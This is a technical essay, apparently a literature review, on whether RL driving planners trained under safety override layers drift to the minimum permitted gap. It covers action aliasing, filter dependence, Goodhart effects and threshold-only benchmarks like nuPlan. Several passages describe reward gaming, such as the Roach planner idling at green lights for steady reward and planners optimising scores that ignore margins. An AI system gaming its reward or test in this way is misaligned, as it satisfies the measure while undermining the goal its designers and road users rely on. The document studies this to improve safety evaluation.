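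The robust action governor is an override layer that considers future gaps as well as the current one. It assumes that the car ahead may accelerate or brake at up to 1.5 m/s², while the controlled car can manage 3 m/s² either way. Before training, the researchers work backwards from the forbidden headways and exclude every state from which the car ahead could force a breach within ten half-second steps. During driving, the governor picks the acceleration closest to the planner's proposal that keeps the next state among those remaining, whatever the car ahead does. The controlled car must therefore respond earlier when it is closing in fast, even though the limit is a plain headway.

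Training began with a controller that aimed for 2.5 s, which is outside the permitted range, so the governor at first had to keep the car from dropping back beyond 2 s. By the end of training, the planner tracked 1.5 s satisfactorily, according to Li and colleagues. A planner trained without the governor also tracked 1.5 s but occasionally broke the distance limits, which the planner with the governor never did during or after training.

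So the planner followed its target rather than a limit, as the theory predicts when the reward peaks inside the permitted range. But the study used only one pair of limits, so it didn't test whether the headway would stay near 1.5 s under a different minimum.

The published headway record is a trace from a validation drive that shows the headway behind one lead vehicle over time. The trace is more informative than the minimum alone, but it does not give the share of driving time spent near either limit. The car also never had to merge or let another vehicle in.

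### What a mean adds to a minimum

*Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) describes a similar experiment and reports both the average and the smallest headway. Its planner learned to follow another car on a motorway, with a reward that peaks at a headway of 2 s. The override layer starts braking when the headway falls to 1.6 s, applying at least 20% of full braking at that point, 50% at 1 s and 100% at 0.5 s. A second rule does the same for TTC, starting at 2.5 s, and the car uses whichever braking is hardest. Each breach of these rules also reduces the planner's reward by 0.1.

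The lead vehicle drove at 17 to 40 m/s on roads with varying grip and braked hard about once an hour. After training, Kuutti and colleagues switched off the override layer and tested each planner for up to ten hours, in 120 scenarios of up to five minutes each. The headways therefore reflect only what the planners had learned.

| Driver | Average headway | Smallest headway | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
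| Simulator's built-in driver | 2.55 s | 1.05 s | 0 |
| Earlier RL planner | 2.01 s | 1.11 s | 0 |
| New planner, trained without override | 2.02 s | 1.53 s | 0 |
| New planner, trained with override | 2.02 s | 1.69 s | 0 |
| Small network, trained with override | 2.03 s | 0.79 s | 0 |
| Small network, trained without override | 1.31 s | 0 s | 120 |

The planner trained with the override layer kept an average gap of 2.02 s, almost exactly its target, and never came as close as 1.6 s. This is hard to call boundary-riding. With that average, it could have spent much of its time near 1.7 s only if it also spent a lot of time well above 2 s, and the reward discouraged both.

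The table also shows that a smallest headway can be misleading about how closely a planner usually follows. Four of the learned planners have nearly the same average headway, but their smallest headways range from 0.79 to 1.69 s. The simulator's built-in driver kept the longest average headway of all, yet its smallest headway was shorter than those of three of these planners. Its smallest headway was shorter than the earlier RL planner's, although it usually stayed half a second further back.

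Which planner kept the larger margin also depends on the unit. The new planner trained with the override layer had a longer minimum headway than the one trained without it, but a shorter minimum gap, at 13.4 m against 15.3 m. Both can be true because a headway of 1.7 s is a short distance at low speed.

Kuutti and colleagues also trained an adversary to drive the leading car, rewarding it for making the headway as short as possible. Both larger networks avoided collisions in these tests, and the one trained with the override layer kept a slightly longer headway on average. This is encouraging for a planner with a 2 s target, but it is little evidence about one whose reward favours the shortest permitted gap.

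### A car can be at the edge because the override layer holds it there

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, trained the fourth car in a line of five to save fuel in congested traffic. The cars exchange positions, speeds and accelerations by radio. The override layer enforces a minimum gap of 2 m to the cars ahead and behind. The other drivers aim for about 30 m/s, and at that speed 2 m is a headway of less than a tenth of a second. No road envelope would permit so short a headway, but the experiment still has a hard minimum and a reward that could push the planner towards it.

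The reward subtracts the car's speed times its acceleration whenever it accelerates, as a measure of fuel use. It also subtracts 500 divided by the gap in metres when a gap is 3 m or less. At 3 m, this gap penalty jumps from zero to 167 per step, about the same as the fuel penalty for accelerating at 5.6 m/s² from 30 m/s. A planner that maximised this reward would have good reason to stay just outside 3 m and would seldom get near the enforced minimum of 2 m. Staying just outside 3 m would leave a margin of about 1 m above that minimum, even though the planner was driving as close as it could without incurring the gap penalty.

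The fuel term might unexpectedly bring the planner to the minimum gap behind the car. In most trials, the car has to accelerate at some point to avoid being hit from behind. Accelerating reduces the reward, so a planner has an incentive to delay it and let the gap behind shrink first. Cheng and colleagues plot the smallest gap in each episode, and with the override layer it never fell below 2 m. As in the merging study, this confirms that the layer worked but doesn't show how large the gap in front or behind usually was.

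In their other experiment, a system did stay at a boundary. They trained a controller to balance a pendulum upright while the override layer kept it within one radian of vertical. Under the first policy, the pendulum moved to the edge of the permitted range and stayed there, because the policy was poor and the layer made only the smallest correction needed. Under the last policy, the pendulum quickly became upright and the layer made no corrections.

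In this case the system stayed at the minimum gap before it had learned anything useful, and training moved it away. This isn't evidence against the theory, because the reward was highest in the middle of the permitted range. But a car can be at the minimum gap even if its planner hasn't learned that driving there earns the most reward. An untrained planner that only pressed the accelerator would end up there too, as long as a layer beneath it made the smallest possible correction.

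There is one report of a driving agent that often came close to a limit, in this case the edge of the road. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) compares several kinds of override layer, and one of its agents learned a safe policy but often let its momentum carry it very close to the right-hand edge. The researchers interpret this as the agent relying on the layer for control. The result may not apply to a following gap, since a car makes no extra progress by driving along the edge of a road.

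### Trained planners and RSS

Early work combining RSS with reinforcement learning mostly kept the idea of RSS but simplified its formula. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) trained a planner for a three-lane motorway and derived its safety rules from RSS. They turned on the following-distance rules only for some of the tests, not during training, so the planner had no chance to learn the minimum gap.

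Their minimum time gap is

2 × (v − v_f) / d_max

where v is the car's speed, v_f is the leader's speed and d_max is the hardest braking the car can manage. With d_max = 5 m/s², a car at 21 m/s behind one at 16 m/s needs a time gap of 2 s. If both cars are travelling at 21 m/s, the minimum is zero. RSS would still require 16 m in that situation with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and both braking rates at 6 m/s². The simplified rule leaves out the leader's sudden braking, which is the main thing the RSS formula protects against. Makantasis and colleagues justify this by assuming that nobody stops suddenly on a motorway.

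Without the rules, the planner crashed in 2% to 4% of scenarios in the SUMO traffic simulator. With them, it never crashed, and its average speed fell by 0.01 to 0.17 m/s. The study doesn't report gaps. The small loss of speed may mean that the planner seldom drove where the rules would intervene, or that the interventions were brief.

The planner's reward includes a penalty for being close to another car, but this penalty shrinks exponentially with distance, and only 5% of it remains three metres beyond a chosen safe distance. The reward also penalises driving below the desired speed, but a car stuck behind a slower one drives at the same speed whether the gap is 20 m or 60 m, so the reward is almost the same for either gap. Rewarding speed therefore doesn't necessarily encourage following closely, although a short gap may help when the car needs to overtake.

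Makantasis and colleagues also compared their planner with the best possible one, which they computed exactly for a simpler simulation. Depending on traffic, the best planner drove at the desired speed 72% to 87% of the time, and the learned one did so 56% to 73% of the time. Training did not reach the optimum here, so even a correct theory of the best policy would not have predicted how this planner drove.

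Another early study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (2019), also uses a minimum gap that depends on the difference in speed between the two cars, plus a fixed distance. When both cars travel at the same speed, the minimum is just the fixed distance, however fast they are going.

*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) names RSS explicitly, but the learned part is the override layer. The planners tested are standard hand-written models of human driving, so the experiment can't show what a trained planner does under RSS. The paper describes RSS as requiring longer following distances than people naturally keep, which leads to frequent interventions. A planner that drove exactly at such a minimum would therefore look cautious beside human traffic, and only its margin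 would show that it was boundary-riding.

More recent work tends to include the safety envelope in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe distance much like that of RSS, one that lets the follower avoid a collision even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. The paper assumes that the follower keeps a constant speed during its reaction time and then brakes as hard as it can, whereas RSS assumes that the follower accelerates during its reaction time. With a reaction time of half a second, two cars at 30 m/s that can both brake at up to 8 m/s² would need a gap of only 15 m.

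The safe distance helps shape the reward and determines which of up to eleven neural networks drives the car, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the envelope from the effect of the reward. If the planner kept extra room, it might have done so because the reward encouraged it. The planner can also only raise or lower its speed in fixed steps, which could leave a margin by accident. Yan and colleagues report better safety and efficiency than earlier methods in simulated two-lane traffic, where the planner receives the exact positions and speeds of the other cars.

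*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model as the planner. The model takes a written description of the traffic as input and chooses whether to change lane or stay. A conventional optimiser then sets the acceleration to reach a reference state while keeping a minimum gap that grows with speed. The optimiser can violate this minimum, with a penalty, so that a solution always exists.

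The trained model doesn't directly control the following gap in this system. Behind a car slower than its reference speed, the optimiser would probably close up until the gap rule holds it back. This boundary-riding would come from the hand-written optimiser, not from RL. The trained model has more effect on cut-in clearance, because it chooses when to change lane.

The reward for those choices strongly favours changing lanes. Before scaling, a lane change receives a bonus of 0.4, unless the car changes lane too often. The penalty for a short distance to the leader in the target lane is 0.2 divided by the distance in metres. Moving in 10 m behind that leader instead of 40 m adds 0.015 to the penalty, and perhaps as much again if that leader is also the nearest vehicle. An extra 1 m/s of speed adds 0.1 to the reward. A further penalty applies to a short TTC, but it is zero when the two cars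 travel at the same speed.

A reward like this does little to make a planner wait for a bigger gap. Shu and colleagues report success rates of 100%, 98% and 84% in light, medium and dense traffic, with three or four lane changes a minute. They measure safety by TTC and success rate, and don't report gaps. They say a very high TTC score may indicate excessive caution, as with a planner that hardly ever changed lanes and just followed the car ahead. But TTC doesn't depend on the gap between cars travelling at the same speed, so the score can't distinguish a planner that follows cautiously from one that follows at the minimum gap.

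Two other studies from 2026 show how much the outcome depends on who chooses the limit. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) enforces a fixed minimum gap of 20 m for a car that drives at 20 to 29 m/s, so the minimum headway falls from 1 s to 0.7 s as the car speeds up. Its reward favours the left-most lane and reaching the end of the road, but does not obviously favour a short gap. Xu and colleagues added various override layers to ten partly trained planners that had never driven with one. Only layers that keep a backup manoeuvre available prevented all collisions, both on the training map and on a new one.

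Xu and colleagues tuned each layer before comparing them. Among the settings that were nearly as safe as the safest, they chose those that let the most traffic through. This is a sensible way to compare the layers fairly, but some of the pressure towards smaller margins may then come from engineers and not from the planner. A planner trained later under the chosen layer would be trained with the margin the engineers had left.

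### Permitted and observed gaps

| Study | Permitted minimum | Gap the reward favours | Recorded gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegde and Bouroche | 0.5 s | An unspecified "desirable" headway | Smallest only, never below 0.5 s |
| Li and colleagues | 1 s (maximum 2 s) | 1.5 s | A trace that follows 1.5 s |
| Kuutti and colleagues | Override brakes from 1.6 s | 2 s | Average 2.02 s, smallest 1.69 s, with the override off |
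| Cheng and colleagues | 2 m | More than 3 m | Smallest only, never below 2 m |
| Makantasis and colleagues | Depends on closing speed, zero at equal speeds | A few metres beyond a fixed distance | None |
| Shu and colleagues | Grows with speed, but the car may break it at a cost | A larger gap, very weakly | None |

None of these six studies reports a distribution of margins for following or cutting in, and none measures gaps under the full RSS formula. The claim that trained planners settle at the minimum gap therefore rests mainly on theory for now.

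In both studies that recorded a usual headway, it matched the reward's target, 0.4 to 0.5 s above the override layer's threshold. These results are evidence that a planner can keep more than the minimum gap when its reward includes a target headway, but not that it will do so when the reward depends only on progress, which is the situation the theory describes.

The missing measurement would take little extra work. In Hegde and Bouroche's moderate traffic, each test checked the headways of four to eight cars at every step of 20 episodes. With about 100 steps per episode, each test produced roughly 10,000 readings, and the published curve shows only the smallest. A histogram of all the readings at several points in training would show whether the cars' usual headway was falling towards 0.5 s.

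## How an override layer changes what a planner learns

In several of these simulations, the override layer was running while the planner trained, so the planner learned from the driving the layer allowed, which wasn't always the driving it had requested. As a result, there can be nothing in training that pushes the planner away from the limit.

### Three requests, one acceleration

Suppose a car is 24 m behind its leader, the minimum gap is 23 m, and the override layer currently allows at most 0.5 m/s² of acceleration. The planner requests 2 m/s². The layer replaces this with the closest permitted acceleration, 0.5 m/s², and the car accelerates at that rate. The simulator computes the reward from what the car did, but the training algorithm credits that reward to the request for 2 m/s².

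With a request for 1 or 3 m/s², the car would have moved in the same way, ended up at the same gap and earned the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They prove that if the permitted actions form a convex set, the layer replaces every unsafe request that lies straight out from a point on the set's edge with that point. If a planner chooses only an acceleration, every request above the limit is therefore replaced with the limit itself. A planner that also steers is less affected, because it can still learn which point along the edge is best.

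In the table below, the reward is simply the acceleration carried out, and the last column subtracts 0.1 times the square of the correction:

| Requested (m/s²) | Carried out (m/s²) | Reward | Reward with a penalty on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

Without the penalty, requesting too much doesn't reduce the planner's reward. The layer may also keep the planner from learning to value short gaps less. In a simulator without the layer, a request for 3 m/s² could end in a crash, and the lost reward would lower the estimated value of the short gaps that led up to it. The layer prevents the crash, so the planner never loses that reward and has no reason to lower its estimate.

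With the penalty, the best request is exactly 0.5 m/s², and a heavier penalty would not change that, because the penalty only affects unsafe requests. It creates a margin only if noise sometimes triggers corrections even for permitted requests, and under the earlier noise model that margin would probably be small.

The type of correction also affects what the planner learns. Moving a request to the nearest permitted action reduces the planner's progress very little, so it gives the planner less incentive to stay clear of the minimum margins than hard braking would.

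### Part of the road or part of the planner

Many training algorithms use two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the planner. The critic predicts the total reward that will follow each request, and the algorithm shifts the actor's requests in the direction that raises this prediction.

Engineers can treat the override layer as part of the environment. The critic then has to learn the layer's effect from experience. If it learns this perfectly, its prediction is flat for all requests beyond the limit, so an actor making such requests gets no signal about which way to change them. A less accurate critic can be better here, because its prediction may slope slightly where it should be flat.

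The alternative is to make the override layer the planner's last step. The critic then evaluates only corrected actions, and the algorithm calculates how a small change in the request would change the corrected action. When the requested acceleration is beyond the limit, raising or lowering it slightly doesn't change the corrected action. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derived the general rule that the corrected policy can improve only in directions the active constraints leave free. If they leave none free, the gradient is zero.

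Gros and colleagues also found a problem with Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action and picks the one with the highest value. If that action is unsafe, the nearest safe action may not be the best safe one. For example, if the planner chooses to accelerate hard while pulling out, the nearest permitted action is to pull out more gently, but it might be better to wait a second. They recommend choosing the best of the permitted actions instead. In plain car-following, where reward rises with acceleration right up to the limit, the nearest permitted action is also the best one.

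Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same wherever engineers put the layer. The training updates are also identical for one family of algorithms, which choose actions at random and estimate only the value of states. The updates differ for deterministic policies, which always make the same request in the same state.

They illustrate this with a drone balancing in one fixed state, where the best action is safe. Without an override layer, the policy reaches that action after 50 updates. When the layer is part of the environment, the policy settles on requesting an unsafe action, and the layer's corrected version is not the best action either. A car could get stuck at the minimum gap in the same way, even if its reward favours a wider one. This boundary-riding would come from a failure to learn, so better training might fix it.

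### Penalising corrections in four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested the two arrangements on a pendulum, a drone, a small robot that must get past obstacles to reach a goal, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. They trained each version seven times. When they made no changes to deal with aliasing, the deterministic algorithm usually did better with the layer in the environment.

They then added a penalty to the reward, equal to a weight w times the squared distance between the request and the correction. These are the average results for the deterministic algorithm, with the layer in the environment and either no penalty or the heaviest one, w = 2:

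| Task | Corrections per test, no penalty | Corrections, w = 2 | Return, no penalty | Return, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Drone | 194 | 46 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Robot among obstacles | 84 | 97 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Building | 17 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |

The return is the total task reward, and closer to zero is better. The drone needed far fewer corrections and flew better. In the building, corrections disappeared but performance got worse.

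The robot task most resembles driving behind a slow leader, because an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, and the best safe route passes close to it. In this task, the heavy penalty led to more corrections and a worse return. With the algorithm that chooses actions at random, corrections rose from 57 to 100 per test. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the need to balance the task against safety, and to how well that algorithm already did without a penalty.

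When the layer is part of the planner, a penalty in the reward doesn't restore the missing gradient. A common remedy is to add the squared correction to the planner's training loss. This term is zero once a request is safe, so it can move an unsafe request to the edge of the permitted set but no further inside. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts future corrections as well as the present one. It can move the policy inside the permitted set, and it did better in the other three tasks.

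In the robot task, though, both remedies led to actions at the safety limit, because the best action for the task was usually unsafe. The direct term worked better. With w = 0.5, it cut corrections from 82 to 44 per test and improved the return from −51 to −26, but the robot still chose actions at the limit.

This is probably the closest experimental parallel to a planner rewarded only for progress, but the limit here applies to actions. A robot can be at the edge of its permitted actions while still far from an obstacle, because it is approaching as fast as the layer allows, so the result doesn't show how far the robot usually was from the obstacles.

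### A drone trained with its filter on

In an earlier study, *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) changed training in three ways. They ran the safety filter during training as well as afterwards, reduced the reward by α times the squared correction, and started each episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe way to continue.

The task was to fly a small drone in a figure of eight, with a reward for staying close to the path. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone couldn't follow the whole path without leaving that space. At the tips of the figure, the safe position that earned the most reward was therefore right at the edge of the permitted space.

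With all three changes and α = 1, the simulated drone scored 214 out of 250. A controller trained without the filter but tested with it scored 200. The share of training steps that broke a constraint fell from 83% to 0.2%, and the drone's inputs changed at less than half the previous rate. Controllers that don't account for the filter tend to chatter, repeatedly pushing against the limit while the filter pushes back. On a real drone, the score rose from 264 to 316 out of 375.

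These are clear gains, but part of them came from the controller learning to rely on the filter. When the researchers switched the filter off, the score fell from 213 to 11 with α = 0.1 and from 214 to 31 with α = 1. It stayed at 211 with α = 10 and at 202 with α = 100. A heavier penalty therefore produced controllers that could fly the path without the filter.

All the controllers broke constraints when the filter was off, including those that could fly without it. Controllers trained with a heavier penalty did so less often. The constraints covered speed and tilt as well as position, so the violations don't show how close the drone usually flew to the edge of its space.

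*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), which covers lane changes, also warns that frequent interventions may make a planner depend too much on the external controller, so its method gradually withdraws the help during training.

Researchers disagree about whether to penalise corrections. *FAITH* (2026) adds no safety term to the task reward and lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that robot policies learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds an "anticipation loss", which pulls each request towards its corrected version to make corrections rarer and smaller. If the filter changes only unsafe requests, this loss has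 the same limitation as the direct term in the robot task, and a planner that requests exactly the limit incurs no loss.

### The optimality theorem

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that training under a filter need not damage the result, despite action aliasing. They start from the largest set of states in which the system can stay safe forever. A perfect filter replaces any action that could take the system out of this set, and leaves every other action unchanged.

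The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and doesn't change over time, that every training episode starts inside the safe set, that the rewards are bounded, and that the reward rule and the system's behaviour stay the same. There are also some technical conditions on the mathematical spaces. It then makes three claims:

1. The system stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
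2. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges when the filter is in place.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy could achieve.

The third claim holds because the filter leaves safe actions alone and replaces all the others. The planner can therefore do anything a safe planner could do and nothing else, so the best return must be the same for both.

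Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot car that had to either reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly round a circle inside a walled square. One of their filters simulates a fallback manoeuvre before it accepts an action, and it allowed no violations in five training runs of each task. The final returns with this filter matched or exceeded those of two standard methods trained without a filter. A second filter, which used a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either standard method.

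This is good evidence that filtering doesn't have to reduce performance. It is consistent with the results on aliasing because the second claim covers only algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee. An algorithm without one may still get stuck where the critic is flat.

The theorem is about return, though, and a policy may earn a high return with no margin. A perfect filter sets the minimum gap, but the reward still determines whether the best policy drives at that minimum or keeps a larger gap.

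Oh and colleagues recommend using the most permissive filter available, which spares a robot needless detours on the way to its goal. With a more permissive filter, however, a car rewarded for following closely would leave a shorter gap. RSS could be more permissive, because it assumes that the rear car brakes only at b_min even if it could brake harder. A filter based on the car's full braking ability would allow gaps that RSS forbids, and a planner that maximised a reward for following closely would use them.

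### A drifting car that needed fewer corrections

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to drift a simulated car along a curve at an initial speed of 60 km/h. The planner chose how tightly the car should turn and also estimated the road's grip. A filter predicted the car's motion ten steps ahead and adjusted the turn to keep the car within 1.5 m of the path.

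Zhou and colleagues show three episodes from different stages of training. In the first, the filter made large adjustments, but the car still strayed so far from the path that the episode ended early. In the second, the adjustments were smaller and the car drove for longer. In the third, the planner requested smooth turns and the filter had little to adjust. The reward did not penalize adjustments.

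Here, fewer corrections did come with a wide margin. On the training track, the car was typically 0.13 m from the path, while the filter allowed 1.5 m. On three new tracks, it was typically 0.26 to 0.39 m away. But the reward was highest exactly on the path, in the middle of the permitted region, so a planner that improved at its task would have moved away from the limits anyway.

The study's corrections are also an imperfect sign of danger. The filter keeps the car on the track but also penalises abrupt changes in the turn, so it can adjust a request that was already safe. Some of the decline in corrections may only reflect smoother requests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that engineers could drop the filter after enough training to save computing time. The drone's fall from 214 to 31 without its filter is a good reason to test the planner without the filter first.

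### Fewer corrections and smaller gaps

Xu and colleagues provide the clearest case of corrections becoming rarer while the cars still drove closer together than people do. They took partly trained planners and continued training them with the override layer running, adding a penalty proportional to how much the layer changed the requested speed and steering. They chose this penalty partly because of aliasing.

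After this extra training, the layer changed 6.1% of the planners' actions instead of 13.7%. With the layer off, the planners' collisions also fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre.

Xu and colleagues then put the planners, with the layer on, into recorded traffic on a German roundabout, replacing 1,264 human-driven vehicles. There were no collisions, and the median travel time fell by 14%. The planners kept smaller minimum gaps than the human drivers had. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car that was 3.89 s away, while the planners had the same chance at 1.39 s. Xu and colleagues say the planners enter whenever the layer certifies the entry as safe, even if the circulating car then has to brake.

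That sounds a lot like driving at the limit, but it may not be. Every car in the simulation was automated and knew the others' routes, so a short gap was less risky than it would be among human drivers. The human drivers were also patient partly because of right of way, which the layer ignores. And the study compares the planners with people, not with the same planners before the extra training, so it can't show whether the gaps shrank as the corrections became rarer.

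### Measuring the margin directly

A low correction count doesn't by itself show how much margin a planner keeps. Suppose two cars each follow a leader at a steady 30 m/s for ten minutes, with a minimum gap of 23 m. One stays at exactly 23 m and the other at 40 m, which is 17 m above the minimum. Both planners output zero acceleration throughout and the layer never intervenes, so their correction logs are identical.

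Only the margin itself tells them apart, and the corrections then help to explain it:

| Usual margin | Corrections | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Many | The planner keeps requesting too much, and the layer holds the car at the limit |
| Near zero | Few | The planner has learned where the limit is and drives there |
| Wide | Few | The planner keeps clear of the limit |
| Wide | Many | The layer intervenes early, or also corrects requests for other reasons, such as smoothness |

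Cheng and colleagues' pendulum fits the first row early in training, and Zhou and colleagues' drifting car fits the third row by the end of training. Xu and colleagues' roundabout planners may belong in the second row, but we would need the full distribution of their margins to confirm that.

An easier test is to raise the minimum by 2 m after training, without retraining. A planner that had settled at 23 m would keep planning for a 23 m gap, and corrections would increase sharply. If the planner receives the minimum as an input, it might drop back to 25 m instead, which would be just as informative. A planner that normally follows at 40 m would continue to do so.

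## Optimising scores that only check a threshold

Engineers train many planners without an override layer, aiming to raise a benchmark score. A simulator computes this score from several tests of each drive. Some of the tests are pass/fail, so a car that stays far above a limit gets the same mark as one that barely stays above it. If another part of the score rewards progress, the planner may score higher by giving up the extra margin.

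A measure often stops tracking what it stood for once people optimise it, which is known as a Goodhart effect. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from driving. An older planner called Roach earned reward for matching a target speed, which was zero at a red light. The lights in its simulator were red most of the time, so in some training runs the car learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Waiting earned a steady reward with no risk of a crash. In many runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but the finished planner still slowed down as it approached green lights.

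### How optimising a measure spoils it

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect in their 2018 paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. A regressional effect comes from noise. If a company tests fifty planners and keeps the top scorer, that planner is probably good but also lucky, and it will drive a little worse than its score suggests. An extremal effect occurs when a pattern holds for ordinary values but not for extreme ones. Among ordinary drivers, a longer time to collision (TTC) may go with better driving, but a car can get the longest TTC by staying parked.

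A causal effect occurs when changing the measure doesn't change the goal, for example because the two only share a cause. Cautious drivers obey minimum-gap rules, but they also look further ahead and leave extra room, so drivers who obey the rules have few crashes. Making a reckless driver obey the minimum gap doesn't make them look further ahead or leave extra room. An adversarial effect occurs when somebody with other aims exploits the measure. For example, a manufacturer might tune its cars for the one route a regulator tests.

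The causal kind is probably the most relevant to a safety envelope. A trained planner keeps the minimum gap because breaking it lowers its reward, not because it is cautious in general, so it may lack the habits that make rule-following human drivers safe.

Jacek Karwowski and colleagues explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) why more training can make a policy worse. Their argument, like the boundary optimality theorem, uses occupancy measures. Each policy is a point in the space of these measures, and together the points form a convex solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and policies further along it get more reward.

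Suppose the training reward points 40° away from the true reward, the one the designers want. At first, training moves the policy straight along the training reward, and the true reward rises too because 40° is less than 90°. Eventually the policy hits a face of the solid and slides along it in whatever direction still raises the training reward. This direction may be more than 90° away from the true reward, in which case each further gain in the score makes the driving worse.

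Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping training before this can happen. If the two rewards are at most 40° apart, any move within 50° of the training reward is harmless, so training should stop once the angle exceeds 50°. The method requires a limit on how wrong the training reward might be, and it may stop training while further improvement would still be safe.

The same thing can happen with a following gap. Suppose the best compromise between risk and traffic flow is 40 m, the permitted minimum is 23 m, and the score rises as the gap shrinks towards that minimum. A planner that starts 100 m behind the vehicle ahead improves both its score and its driving until the gap reaches 40 m. As it closes from 40 m to 23 m, its score keeps improving but its driving gets worse. The planner passes the safety test throughout, so the score doesn't show this decline.

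A pass/fail test gives every passing plan the same score, so it doesn't by itself lead a planner to drive near the limit. For that to happen, another part of the reward has to favour smaller margins.

### What a time-to-collision test leaves free

nuPlan (2023), a widely used benchmark built from recorded city driving, tests TTC in this way. At each moment, the simulator moves the car and the surrounding road users forward at their present speeds and headings, in steps of 0.1 s for up to 3 s. The TTC is the first time at which the car's outline overlaps another. If there is no overlap within 3 s, the TTC is infinite. The car passes if its TTC never falls to 0.95 s during the scenario. *ASSCG* (2026), a recent planning study, still uses this threshold and describes anything above it as safe.

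NAVSIM, a related benchmark that judges a single four-second plan, sets the TTC threshold at 0.9 s. This test requires very little distance, although Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) write in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that it ensures a "safe distance" from other road users. A car at 15 m/s behind one at 10 m/s closes at 5 m/s, so it passes the test with a gap of about 5 m. RSS would require 22 m with the parameters that gave a minimum of 23 m on the motorway. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, RSS still requires 12 m, but the TTC test accepts any gap.

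The test is also easy to pass. A baseline tested by Dauner and colleagues, which drives straight on at its current speed whatever the traffic does, passed in 88.8% of ordinary scenes, compared with 97.9% for human drivers. NAVSIM therefore filters out most easy scenes before testing planners.

Cut-in clearance gets even less protection. nuPlan's TTC test counts vehicles ahead, crossing traffic and, when the car is changing lanes or in an intersection, vehicles beside it, but not vehicles behind. A car that pulls in just ahead of another vehicle therefore isn't penalised once that vehicle is behind it, however hard the other driver has to brake.

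nuPlan's viewer does plot the smallest TTC in each scenario, so researchers can see how close to the threshold a planner came. Only the score throws this information away.

### From a test to a training reward

CaRL, the planner that Jaeger and colleagues trained, uses a similar test in its reward. At each step, the planner earns

reward = (route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − (terminal penalty)

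The penalty factors are 1 when the planner obeys the rules and smaller when it breaks them. A collision ends the episode. For TTC, the simulator forecasts everyone's motion one second ahead, and the factor drops to 0.5 if the car's outline would overlap another in that time. It stays at 0.5 for 500 steps in the CARLA simulator (50 s at the training rate) and until the end of the episode in nuPlan.

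In nuPlan, a perfect drive earns 100 points, 60 for staying in the simulation without a serious infraction and 40 for completing the route. A car making steady progress loses 20 points if it breaches the time-to-collision (TTC) limit at the very start, and 10 if it does so halfway through. It loses no points whether it keeps its TTC at 1.1 s or at 10 s.

The long penalty gives the planner some reason to stay clear of the threshold, because other drivers are unpredictable and a small misjudgement can trigger it. But the earlier model of noisy gaps suggests that a heavier penalty adds only a little margin if the noise is small.

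Jaeger and colleagues point out that the discount factor favours finishing the route sooner, even though its length is fixed and the total reward for completing it doesn't depend on the car's speed. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward five seconds away counts for only about 60% of an immediate one. Before they added the 60 points for staying in the simulation, their planners drove aggressively in nuPlan's short scenarios and put less weight on avoiding collisions.

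They tested CaRL on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios in which the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements:

| Driver | Overall score | Scenarios passed on TTC |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 91.3 | 92.0% |
| CaRL, reward matched to the nuPlan score | 93.9 | 93.5% |
| Best rule-based planner | 92.8 | 93.3% |
| Recorded human driving | 96.4 | 96.8% |

CaRL failed the TTC test in about 89 scenarios and the human drivers in about 36. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CaRL, because the recorded traffic had reacted to the human driver but couldn't react to the planner. The figures also count only breaches, so they don't show whether CaRL usually passed with a TTC of 1 s or 10 s.

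### Four stages between a plan and its score

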